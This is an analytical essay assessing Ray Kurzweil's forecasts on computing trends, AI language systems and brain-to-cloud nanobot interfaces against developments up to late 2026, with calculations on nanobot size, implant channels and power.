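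Kurzweil agreed that his law was not a law of physics, but compared it to thermodynamics. He argued that the overall trajectory of technology is predictable even though individual projects aren't, just as a gas behaves predictably even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. But a cubic centimeter of air contains more than 10^19 molecules, so their random variations average out to less than one part in a billion. With a hundred independent chip projects, the variations would be about 10 percent, and real projects aren't independent, since many rely on the same few manufacturers. Averaging also doesn't explain why the total should grow exponentially.

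His answer to "until they don't" was better. He wrote that Allen had confused one technology with the longer trend. Engineers in the 1950s could shrink vacuum tubes only so far, but the pressure to find a replacement grew as they approached that limit. This has happened several times in computing, though it doesn't guarantee that a replacement will always turn up.

On software, Kurzweil cited a calculation by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Better algorithms alone roughly doubled the speed every year, but for a single, well-defined kind of problem.

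Kurzweil also used the genome to argue that the brain can't be as varied as Allen thought. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a separate instruction for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would fill about 450 trillion bytes. The human genome holds less than a billion bytes, and Kurzweil put the brain's share of its design information at tens of millions of bytes. The brain's design must therefore be highly repetitive. He mentioned "on the order of a billion" pattern recognizers in the cortex, more than three times the number he later said at TED that he had counted.

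The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. But Allen and Greaves had said that the environment shapes circuits too, and Kurzweil accepted that learning adds a lot of information. A short set of instructions can also produce something very hard to understand, so the genome's small size doesn't refute their argument that the brain's complexity slows progress in understanding it.

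### The route AI took

Engineers built AI mostly from scratch, by training large neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, on enormous amounts of text. They did this without the deep scientific theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves had considered indispensable. Any current chatbot can explain why a tightrope walker needs good balance. One commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, an online discussion of the essay, guessed that by the time AI could make that inference, "Strong AI is likely not to be far off."

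Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, said that machines could surpass the brain without anyone understanding it. He was right that this understanding wasn't needed, but he was thinking of scanning and simulating a brain, which nobody has done with a human one.

Kurzweil was closer to being right than Allen and Greaves, because so much did depend on computing power. The New Republic's *The Prophet* describes how a lack of it held back early neural networks in the 1960s, when Kurzweil was starting out, and how he never doubted that computers would catch up. He was less right about where AI's methods would come from. In his reply to Allen, he proposed studying the brain's modules to find them. He admitted that much of AI had progressed without such help, and AI mostly continued to do so.

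None of this removes what is slowing neuroscience. A company can build a chatbot without knowing how the brain represents a sentence, but it would probably need to know that to send a sentence into someone's neocortex.

### From Watson to the transformer

Kurzweil's main evidence at TED that machines were mastering language was Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He reported the score correctly. Watson finished with $77,147, and its two opponents had $45,600 between them. The science writer Matt Ridley also cited the "meringue harangue" answer as an example of wordplay that people had thought computers couldn't handle.

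But Watson was a poor example of a brain-like algorithm. IBM's engineers had it generate many possible answers to each clue, then used more than a hundred scoring methods to check details such as dates, places and grammar. A final program combined the scores. This was closer to the Swiss Army knife that Nancy Kanwisher described at the same conference than to one circuit repeated 300 million times. Watson also answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities." Its chief designer, David Ferrucci, joked in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* that Watson knew it had won because he had told it so.

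The technique Kurzweil did compare to his own theory was the hierarchical hidden Markov model. The ordinary kind, with a single level, uses the probability that one hidden state, such as a word, follows another and the probability that a state produces a given sound. For states z and sounds x, the probability of a whole sequence is

P(x, z) = P(z₁)P(x₁|z₁) × P(z₂|z₁)P(x₂|z₂) × P(z₃|z₂)P(x₃|z₃) × …

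A speech recognizer looks for the words that make this product largest. In the hierarchical version, each state can contain a smaller model, so the model of a phrase steps through models of its words, and each word's model steps through models of its sounds. This structure is much like Kurzweil's recognizers for strokes, letters and words.

The weakness is that each state depends only on the one before. Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are missing." To choose "are" over "is," the model has to carry the plural from "keys" past "cabinet," so it needs separate states for singular and plural subjects. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so twenty such facts multiply it by about a million. A hierarchy helps only if it has a suitable level, where a higher state can hold the fact while the model processes the words in between.

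The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), doesn't have this restriction. It represents each word as a list of numbers and lets each position in a text draw directly on the others, or, in a chatbot, on all the earlier ones. It scores how relevant each word is, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the words' information in those proportions. Suppose that, when the model is choosing the verb, "keys" scores 4 and "cabinet" scores 1. Ignoring the other words, "keys" gets a weight of

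e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 0.95

so the plural wins. Nobody programs a rule about subjects and verbs. The model learns how to score words during training, and it repeats the process through many layers.

This bears some resemblance to Kurzweil's account of the neocortex. The layers share one design, and adding more layers and more training has produced new abilities, roughly as he says happened with the neocortex. But the layers needn't correspond to letters, words and phrases. Signals also travel only upward within a single step, so there is no equivalent of the "apple" recognizer alerting the E recognizers below it.

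Kurzweil's own group at Google moved in the same direction. In 2017 it helped bring Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, to Gmail. Brian Strope and Kurzweil introduced it in the language of the talk, as a hierarchy of modules that learn and recognize patterns. But the system Henderson and colleagues (2017) described was a neural network. It turned an email and each possible reply into lists of numbers and picked the replies that matched best. In *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), Cer and colleagues, including Kurzweil, did something similar for sentences in general, giving those with similar meanings similar numbers. The more accurate of the two versions they released was a transformer.

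### Search engines and Mary

Kurzweil predicted that search engines would start reading for understanding by 2024. In October 2019 Google added BERT, a language model built from transformers, to its search engine. One of Google's examples was a search about whether a Brazilian traveling to the United States needed a visa. The old system had overlooked the word "to" and returned results for Americans going to Brazil. In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries above the results for users in the United States.

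Kurzweil therefore got this prediction right, and on time, though the system's understanding was uneven. Soon after the launch, one summary recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Google's model also learns from a vast amount of text in advance and then writes its answer from the far fewer pages the search engine finds, rather than reading billions of pages for each search.

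His example of Mary was harder to achieve, because Google would have to connect new research with an old remark of hers and tell her about it unprompted. Google Now, an assistant from 2012, could already show traffic warnings and flight times unprompted, but it couldn't make that kind of connection. OpenAI's Pulse came closer in September 2025. It did research overnight based on a user's past conversations and presented the results in the morning.

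The proactive assistants launched in 2026, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, can also act on a user's behalf. Kurzweil described the product well in his example of Mary, though his date was a year or two early and he picked the wrong company.

Gary Marcus, who also criticized Kurzweil's theory, had been much more doubtful about machines and language. In a November 2012 New Yorker article on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, he welcomed its progress but thought such networks had no obvious way to make logical inferences and would probably have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling." Today's models handle family relationships easily and write long mathematical proofs that other software checks line by line. His forecast of what neural networks would be able to do was too pessimistic, although they still produce false statements that sound confident.

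His narrower claim, that Kurzweil's recognizers wouldn't be enough for language, has held up better, because the systems that succeeded work differently. A transformer can tell "The dog chased the cat" from "The cat chased the dog" because it tracks each word's position and combines each word with the words around it.

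## Can brains be connected to a cloud neocortex in the 2030s?

At TED, Kurzweil spent only a few sentences on how the connection would work. He had given Fortune a little more detail in January 2013, saying that the nanobots would be computers the size of blood cells and that the link would use Wi-Fi, so nobody would need a plug in the neck like those in *The Matrix*.

On StarTalk, Kurzweil said that engineers already knew how to make such devices communicate with neurons, since people with Parkinson's disease have computer connections in their brains. Those implants show that neurons respond to electricity, but they send steady pulses through a wire more than a millimeter thick to one small region, and the pulses carry no information that the patient can use in thinking.

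### How the date has moved

Kurzweil seems to have postponed nanobots by less than the decade implied by TED's summary of his 2005 talk, which gives a date of the 2020s. In the transcript, he expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain by the 2020s, but he put nanobots inside the brain in a scenario for 2029. Kurzweil (2007) gave the same year, and in *Accelerating Intelligence*, he expected billions of them in the brain's capillaries by then.

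In his 2014 TED talk, Kurzweil predicted that brains would be connected to a cloud neocortex "twenty years from now," or in 2034. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that our thinking would be "largely nonbiological" by the late 2030s, a line the science writer Sam Kean quoted in *We Are the Borg*, his review for The American Scholar.

Kurzweil's predicted date therefore slipped by five to ten years between 2005 and 2024. It still got closer, from 24 years away to about 15. But nobody has yet put a nanobot of this kind into a human brain, and with three years left, the 2029 prediction will almost certainly miss its date.

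In September 2026, Kurzweil was still predicting human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, according to itmania.hu's Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. It reported an expected millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045, a thousandth of the figure he gave on StarTalk.

### How small would a nanobot have to be?

Kurzweil gave no figures at TED for how fast technology shrinks, but in earlier talks he had put the rate at a hundredfold in volume per decade. Over 20 years that makes 10,000-fold in volume, and the reduction in length is the cube root:

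10,000^(1/3) ≈ 21.5

A red blood cell is about 8 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) across. To have a device that size in 2034, engineers needed one about 170 micrometers across in 2014 and one about 32 across in 2025.

In December 2025 Marc Miskin of the University of Pennsylvania, David Blaauw of the University of Michigan and colleagues presented the smallest programmable robots so far. Each robot has a computer, a temperature sensor and solar cells, and swims by using an electric field to push ions through the surrounding liquid. Each measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometers, roughly the size Kurzweil's trend implied for 2015.

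This robot has about 6,000 times the volume of a cube 8 micrometers wide. If its volume shrank a hundredfold per decade, reaching that size would take another 19 years, until 2044. Kurzweil also gave a slightly faster rate, 5.6-fold in length per decade, which would give 2042. Either way, his prediction would be about a decade late, assuming everything in the robot can shrink at the same pace.

A nanobot small enough to fit in a capillary probably can't connect to the cloud by radio. Wi-Fi uses waves about 12 centimeters long, and the nanobot's antenna would be about 15,000 times shorter, which would make it very bad at sending them. Engineers who build tiny implants often use light or ultrasound instead. In 2025 a team at Cornell described an implant about 300 micrometers long that recorded from a mouse's brain for more than a year and sent out its data as infrared light. *Distributed implantable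 microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* (Nurmikko, 2026) reviews networks of silicon chips the size of a grain of sand, which can each sense or stimulate neurons independently but are still far too big for a capillary.

Even 8 micrometers might not be small enough. Red blood cells fold to squeeze through capillaries narrower than they are. A stiff chip would get stuck, and the tissue beyond it could lose its blood supply.

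### How many channels?

If each of Kurzweil's 300 million modules needs its own channel, current implants are a long way off. The implant that Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, first put into a person in January 2024 has 1,024 electrodes. Going from there to 300 million takes

log₂(300,000,000 / 1,024) ≈ 18 doublings

If the number of channels doubled every year, as Kurzweil expects of information technology, it would reach 300 million in 2042. At the rate neuroscientists measured in 2011, a doubling every 7.4 years, this would take about 130 years, and at the more recent rate of every 4.5 years, about 80. In 2025, Neuralink announced a faster plan, for more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028. At that pace, it would reach 300 million around 2040, but it may not achieve this. In its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, most of the electrode threads pulled out of the brain within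 weeks, although he could still move a cursor with the rest.

Kurzweil could reply that he doesn't need 300 million channels. On StarTalk he said that evolution had put the extra neocortex at the top of the hierarchy, and that the cloud would extend it in the same way. If only the top 1 percent of modules needed a link, 3 million channels would be enough. Reaching that number takes between 11 and 12 doublings, so yearly doubling would achieve it by about 2036, within his forecast. At 4.5 years per doubling, it would still take about half a century. Someone would also have to find the top modules first, and nobody has shown that the modules exist.

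Anatomy suggests that joining two pieces of neocortex takes a lot of wiring. About 200 million nerve fibers connect the brain's left and right halves. People can live without these fibers, which surgeons have cut in some patients to treat epilepsy, but in experiments with such patients, information available to one half of the brain is often unavailable to the other.

### Getting in, staying powered and doing no harm

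The neuroscientist David Linden made the most specific objections to brain nanobots in *The Singularity is Far* (2011). He was responding to an earlier forecast that nanobots would create virtual reality from inside the nervous system by the late 2020s.

Kurzweil's nanobots would be seven micrometers across, about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body. The gaps between brain cells are tiny and contain cables of protein and sugar that carry signals. Linden compared the nanobot to a Volkswagen Beetle entering a parking lot full of SUVs stacked in every direction, half an inch apart, with vital cables running between them. Even with a jet engine and a cutting laser, he argued, the nanobot would leave "a trail of destruction."

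The nanobot would also need a power source, and it would have to evade microglia, the brain's immune cells, which engulf foreign bodies. Linden thought engineers might solve these problems eventually, but not in the 2020s. Around 2015 he told Miles, in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*, that the 2030s were also too early. James Friend, an engineer who works on medical nanotechnology, was much more hopeful in the same article. He expected usable brain nanobots within two to five years, or by about 2020 at the latest, perhaps to prevent epileptic seizures, though he thought regulators might never approve them.

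Linden's parking lot objection matters less if the nanobots stay in the capillaries. Most neurons in the cortex lie within a few hundredths of a millimeter of a capillary, close enough in principle for a sensor to pick up their activity. But each nanobot would have to stay in place without blocking blood flow, and sense and stimulate neurons through the vessel wall.

The most detailed favorable proposal has the nanobots leave the capillaries anyway. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins et al., 2019) describes three kinds: one inside neurons, where outgoing signals begin, one beside the synapses, and one inside the glial cells that support neurons. Together they would transmit up to 6 × 10^16 bits per second through optical fibers filling 30 cubic centimeters, about 2 percent of the brain's volume. Robert Freitas, who co-wrote the paper, had designed the robotic red blood cell that Kurzweil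 showed at TED in 2005. The paper usefully lists what a full connection would need, but nobody has built any of the three robots, and the fibers are a big departure from Wi-Fi.

Kurzweil's version might work with much less data. If each of 300 million nanobots sent one bit every thousandth of a second to show whether its module was active, together they would send 300 billion bits per second. That is 1/200,000 of the rate Martins and colleagues planned for, but still about a hundred times what a fast home Wi-Fi connection carries.

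Heat may be harder to deal with. The Pennsylvania and Michigan robot runs on about 75 nanowatts, which is very little, but 300 million of them would use

300,000,000 × 75 nanowatts ≈ 22 watts

The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, so the nanobots would roughly double the heat it must shed. Nurmikko also treats power as a central problem for chips in the brain, since it has to reach every chip through the skin and skull.

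The best experimental answer to Linden came from Deblina Sarkar's laboratory at MIT in November 2025. Her team attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to monocytes, a type of immune cell, and injected them into mice. The monocytes carried the devices through the blood and into the brain, where they settled in an area the team had deliberately inflamed. Near-infrared light from outside the head then powered the devices, which stimulated nearby neurons. Sarkar calls the technology "circulatronics."

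Attaching the devices to the body's own cells deals with much of what Linden worried about, including immune attack. The electronics are also already as small as Kurzweil wanted. But these devices contain no computer and don't record anything. They go wherever there is inflammation, whereas for a cloud neocortex each one would have to reach a particular group of neurons.

### What brain implants could do by late 2026

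The implants that work best in people still require surgery, and few people have them. Oreskovic (2026) put Neuralink's total at roughly a dozen in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, but that seems out of date, since the company had reported 21 trial participants that January. Its rival Synchron had implanted ten people by 2025. Synchron's 16-electrode device comes closest to Kurzweil's route, because doctors thread it through a vein in the neck into a large vein beside the brain's movement areas.

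Progress has been most impressive in speech. Marcus said on StarTalk that nobody knew how to read a sentence out of a brain. In 2023 two teams decoded sentences from the brains of women who could no longer speak intelligibly, at 62 and 78 words per minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 Card and colleagues reached 97.5 percent accuracy for a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, though he spoke at only about 32 words per minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. *Brain implant restores gestures, speech for some paralysis patients through virtual avatars* (Stoddard, September 2026) describes an implant that lets paralyzed people talk and gesture at the same time.

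These results test an old extrapolation. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) reported that people could send a computer 2 bits per minute through a brain-computer link in 2002, and 40 bits per minute, or five letters, in 2006. Without naming Kurzweil, he wrote that believers in the Singularity concluded such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. He thought the argument ignored how hard people had to concentrate to send each bit, and that removing this limit would require knowing much more about how thoughts relate to brain activity.

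The forecast was wrong. The best result around 2020 was 90 characters, or about 18 words, per minute, from a paralyzed man who imagined writing by hand. But Nordmann was too dismissive. Speeds rose from five letters, or about one word, per minute in 2006 to 78 words per minute in 2023, doubling about every 2.7 years. Researchers also got around his objection by using implants that mostly read the brain's commands to the lips, tongue and jaw, so they didn't need to know how the brain represents thoughts. In 2025 Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy.

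All of this took only a few hundred electrodes, which suggests that a useful link could need far fewer than 300 million channels. But such a link would be for talking, and people can already talk to a chatbot without an implant. Kurzweil's argument for going further was that fingers are slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, however much their senses take in. They concluded that someone with a brain implant would communicate no faster than over a telephone. Kurzweil could answer that some of the thinking would happen in the cloud, which would raise the limit. That would only work if the brain and the cloud could exchange unfinished thoughts, which no implant has made possible.

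Sending information into the brain is less advanced than reading it out. In 2021, Fernández and colleagues reported that a blind woman could recognize some letters when they stimulated her visual cortex through 96 electrodes. A phone screen gives a sighted person far more information than that.

### Subsense

In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old California company that wants to connect brains to computers without surgery. According to Oreskovic, the user would inhale charged nanoparticles, as with an allergy spray. Once the particles were in the brain, magnetic coils in a cap would control them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. At the launch event, Kurzweil said he ultimately wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain.

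Subsense had raised $27 million and was doing some experiments on mice. The cap on display was a non-working mock-up. In its press release, Subsense (2026) called itself "preclinical" and linked its work to Kurzweil's TED talk and to his 2003 statement preferring nanobots to surgical implants. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Subsense* that the company plans to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease first and sell a consumer device later.

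Subsense's particles are simpler than Kurzweil's nanobots because they rely on equipment outside the head, so no computer has to fit into 8 micrometers. But a magnetic field from outside the skull spreads over millimeters or more of brain, so it would affect a huge number of neurons at once unless Subsense can make particles respond separately. Kurzweil's decision to join Subsense shows that he takes the idea seriously, but it isn't independent support for his forecast.

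### Could a brain use the extra modules?

Christof Koch doubted that better technology would be enough. In his 2013 review of *How to Create a Mind*, which Scientific American quotes, he accepted that computing power and brain data were growing exponentially, but said that understanding was growing "sublinearly," or more slowly than a straight line. Questions about cortical circuits that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had raised in 1962 were still unanswered. Linden had made a similar argument about the human genome: sequencing became exponentially cheaper, but nobody could tell from the finished sequence how a fertilized egg becomes a baby.

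The speech implants weaken this objection, at least for reading from the brain. Their software learned the connection between brain activity and words from examples, without a theory of how the brain produces language. Researchers collected the examples by asking a patient to try to say sentences they had chosen, so they knew which words went with the recorded activity. But training a system to put an idea into someone's head would require examples of the activity that idea produces in that person's brain, and for most ideas nobody knows how to collect those examples.

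Kean asked whether a brain could make sense of an outside computer, or whether connecting the two would produce an incoherent jumble. One of his examples came from Kurzweil's own 2024 book. Watson correctly answered a *Jeopardy!* clue about the European Parliament, but its third guess was "universal suffrage," which isn't the right kind of thing. Kurzweil took this as a sign that Watson's thinking was "quite alien to our own." At TED, though, Kurzweil had used Watson as an example of techniques like the neocortex's. If his 2024 view is right, the talk has weaker support for treating a cloud neocortex as more of what the brain already has.

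However, brains are good at learning to use strange signals. People with cochlear implants learn to understand speech from about two dozen electrodes in the inner ear. In 2018, Hampson and colleagues had a computer do a small part of a memory task. It recorded activity in the hippocampus, a structure that helps to form memories, calculated what the next group of neurons should do, and stimulated them to do it. Patients' scores rose by about 35 percent. This is the best evidence that a brain can use an outside module, but the computer had learned its patterns from each patient's own neurons.

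Under Kurzweil's theory, borrowing modules would be harder than he suggested. He said at TED that we build the hierarchy of modules with our own thinking, so a new module would start out blank. A billion blank modules wouldn't help in his example, where he has three seconds to think of something clever to say to Chris Anderson. On StarTalk he said that some cloud modules could come with knowledge already loaded. But that knowledge would have to connect to the patterns the user's brain had learned for Anderson, for TED and for what counts as funny, and those differ from person to person. A cloud neocortex might need years of learning alongside its user before it was useful.

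### Would it still be you?

Even if it all works, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns, people who radically enhance themselves may "end their life in the process" without knowing it, because after too many changes the person who remains may be someone else. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) printed her warning beside Kurzweil's answer to the same question, whether we should merge with AI. He said that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans."

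Kurzweil's answer is about the species, but Schneider is asking about the individual. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argued that enhancement raises a problem for his own view of the self, which is that a person is a pattern that survives while the atoms of the body come and go. Enhancement changes the pattern, so he needs to say how much change a person can survive. Ordinary life also changes people a great deal, and few would say that a 60-year-old has replaced the child of six. Perhaps gradual change is harmless however far it goes. Schneider's point is that nobody has shown this, and that someone who wrongly relied on it would not survive to discover the mistake.

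Borrowing some modules from the cloud for three seconds, as in the scene with Chris Anderson, would probably change a person about as much as looking something up. Kurzweil's prediction for the late 2030s is more serious, because someone whose thinking was largely nonbiological would lose most of it whenever the connection failed.
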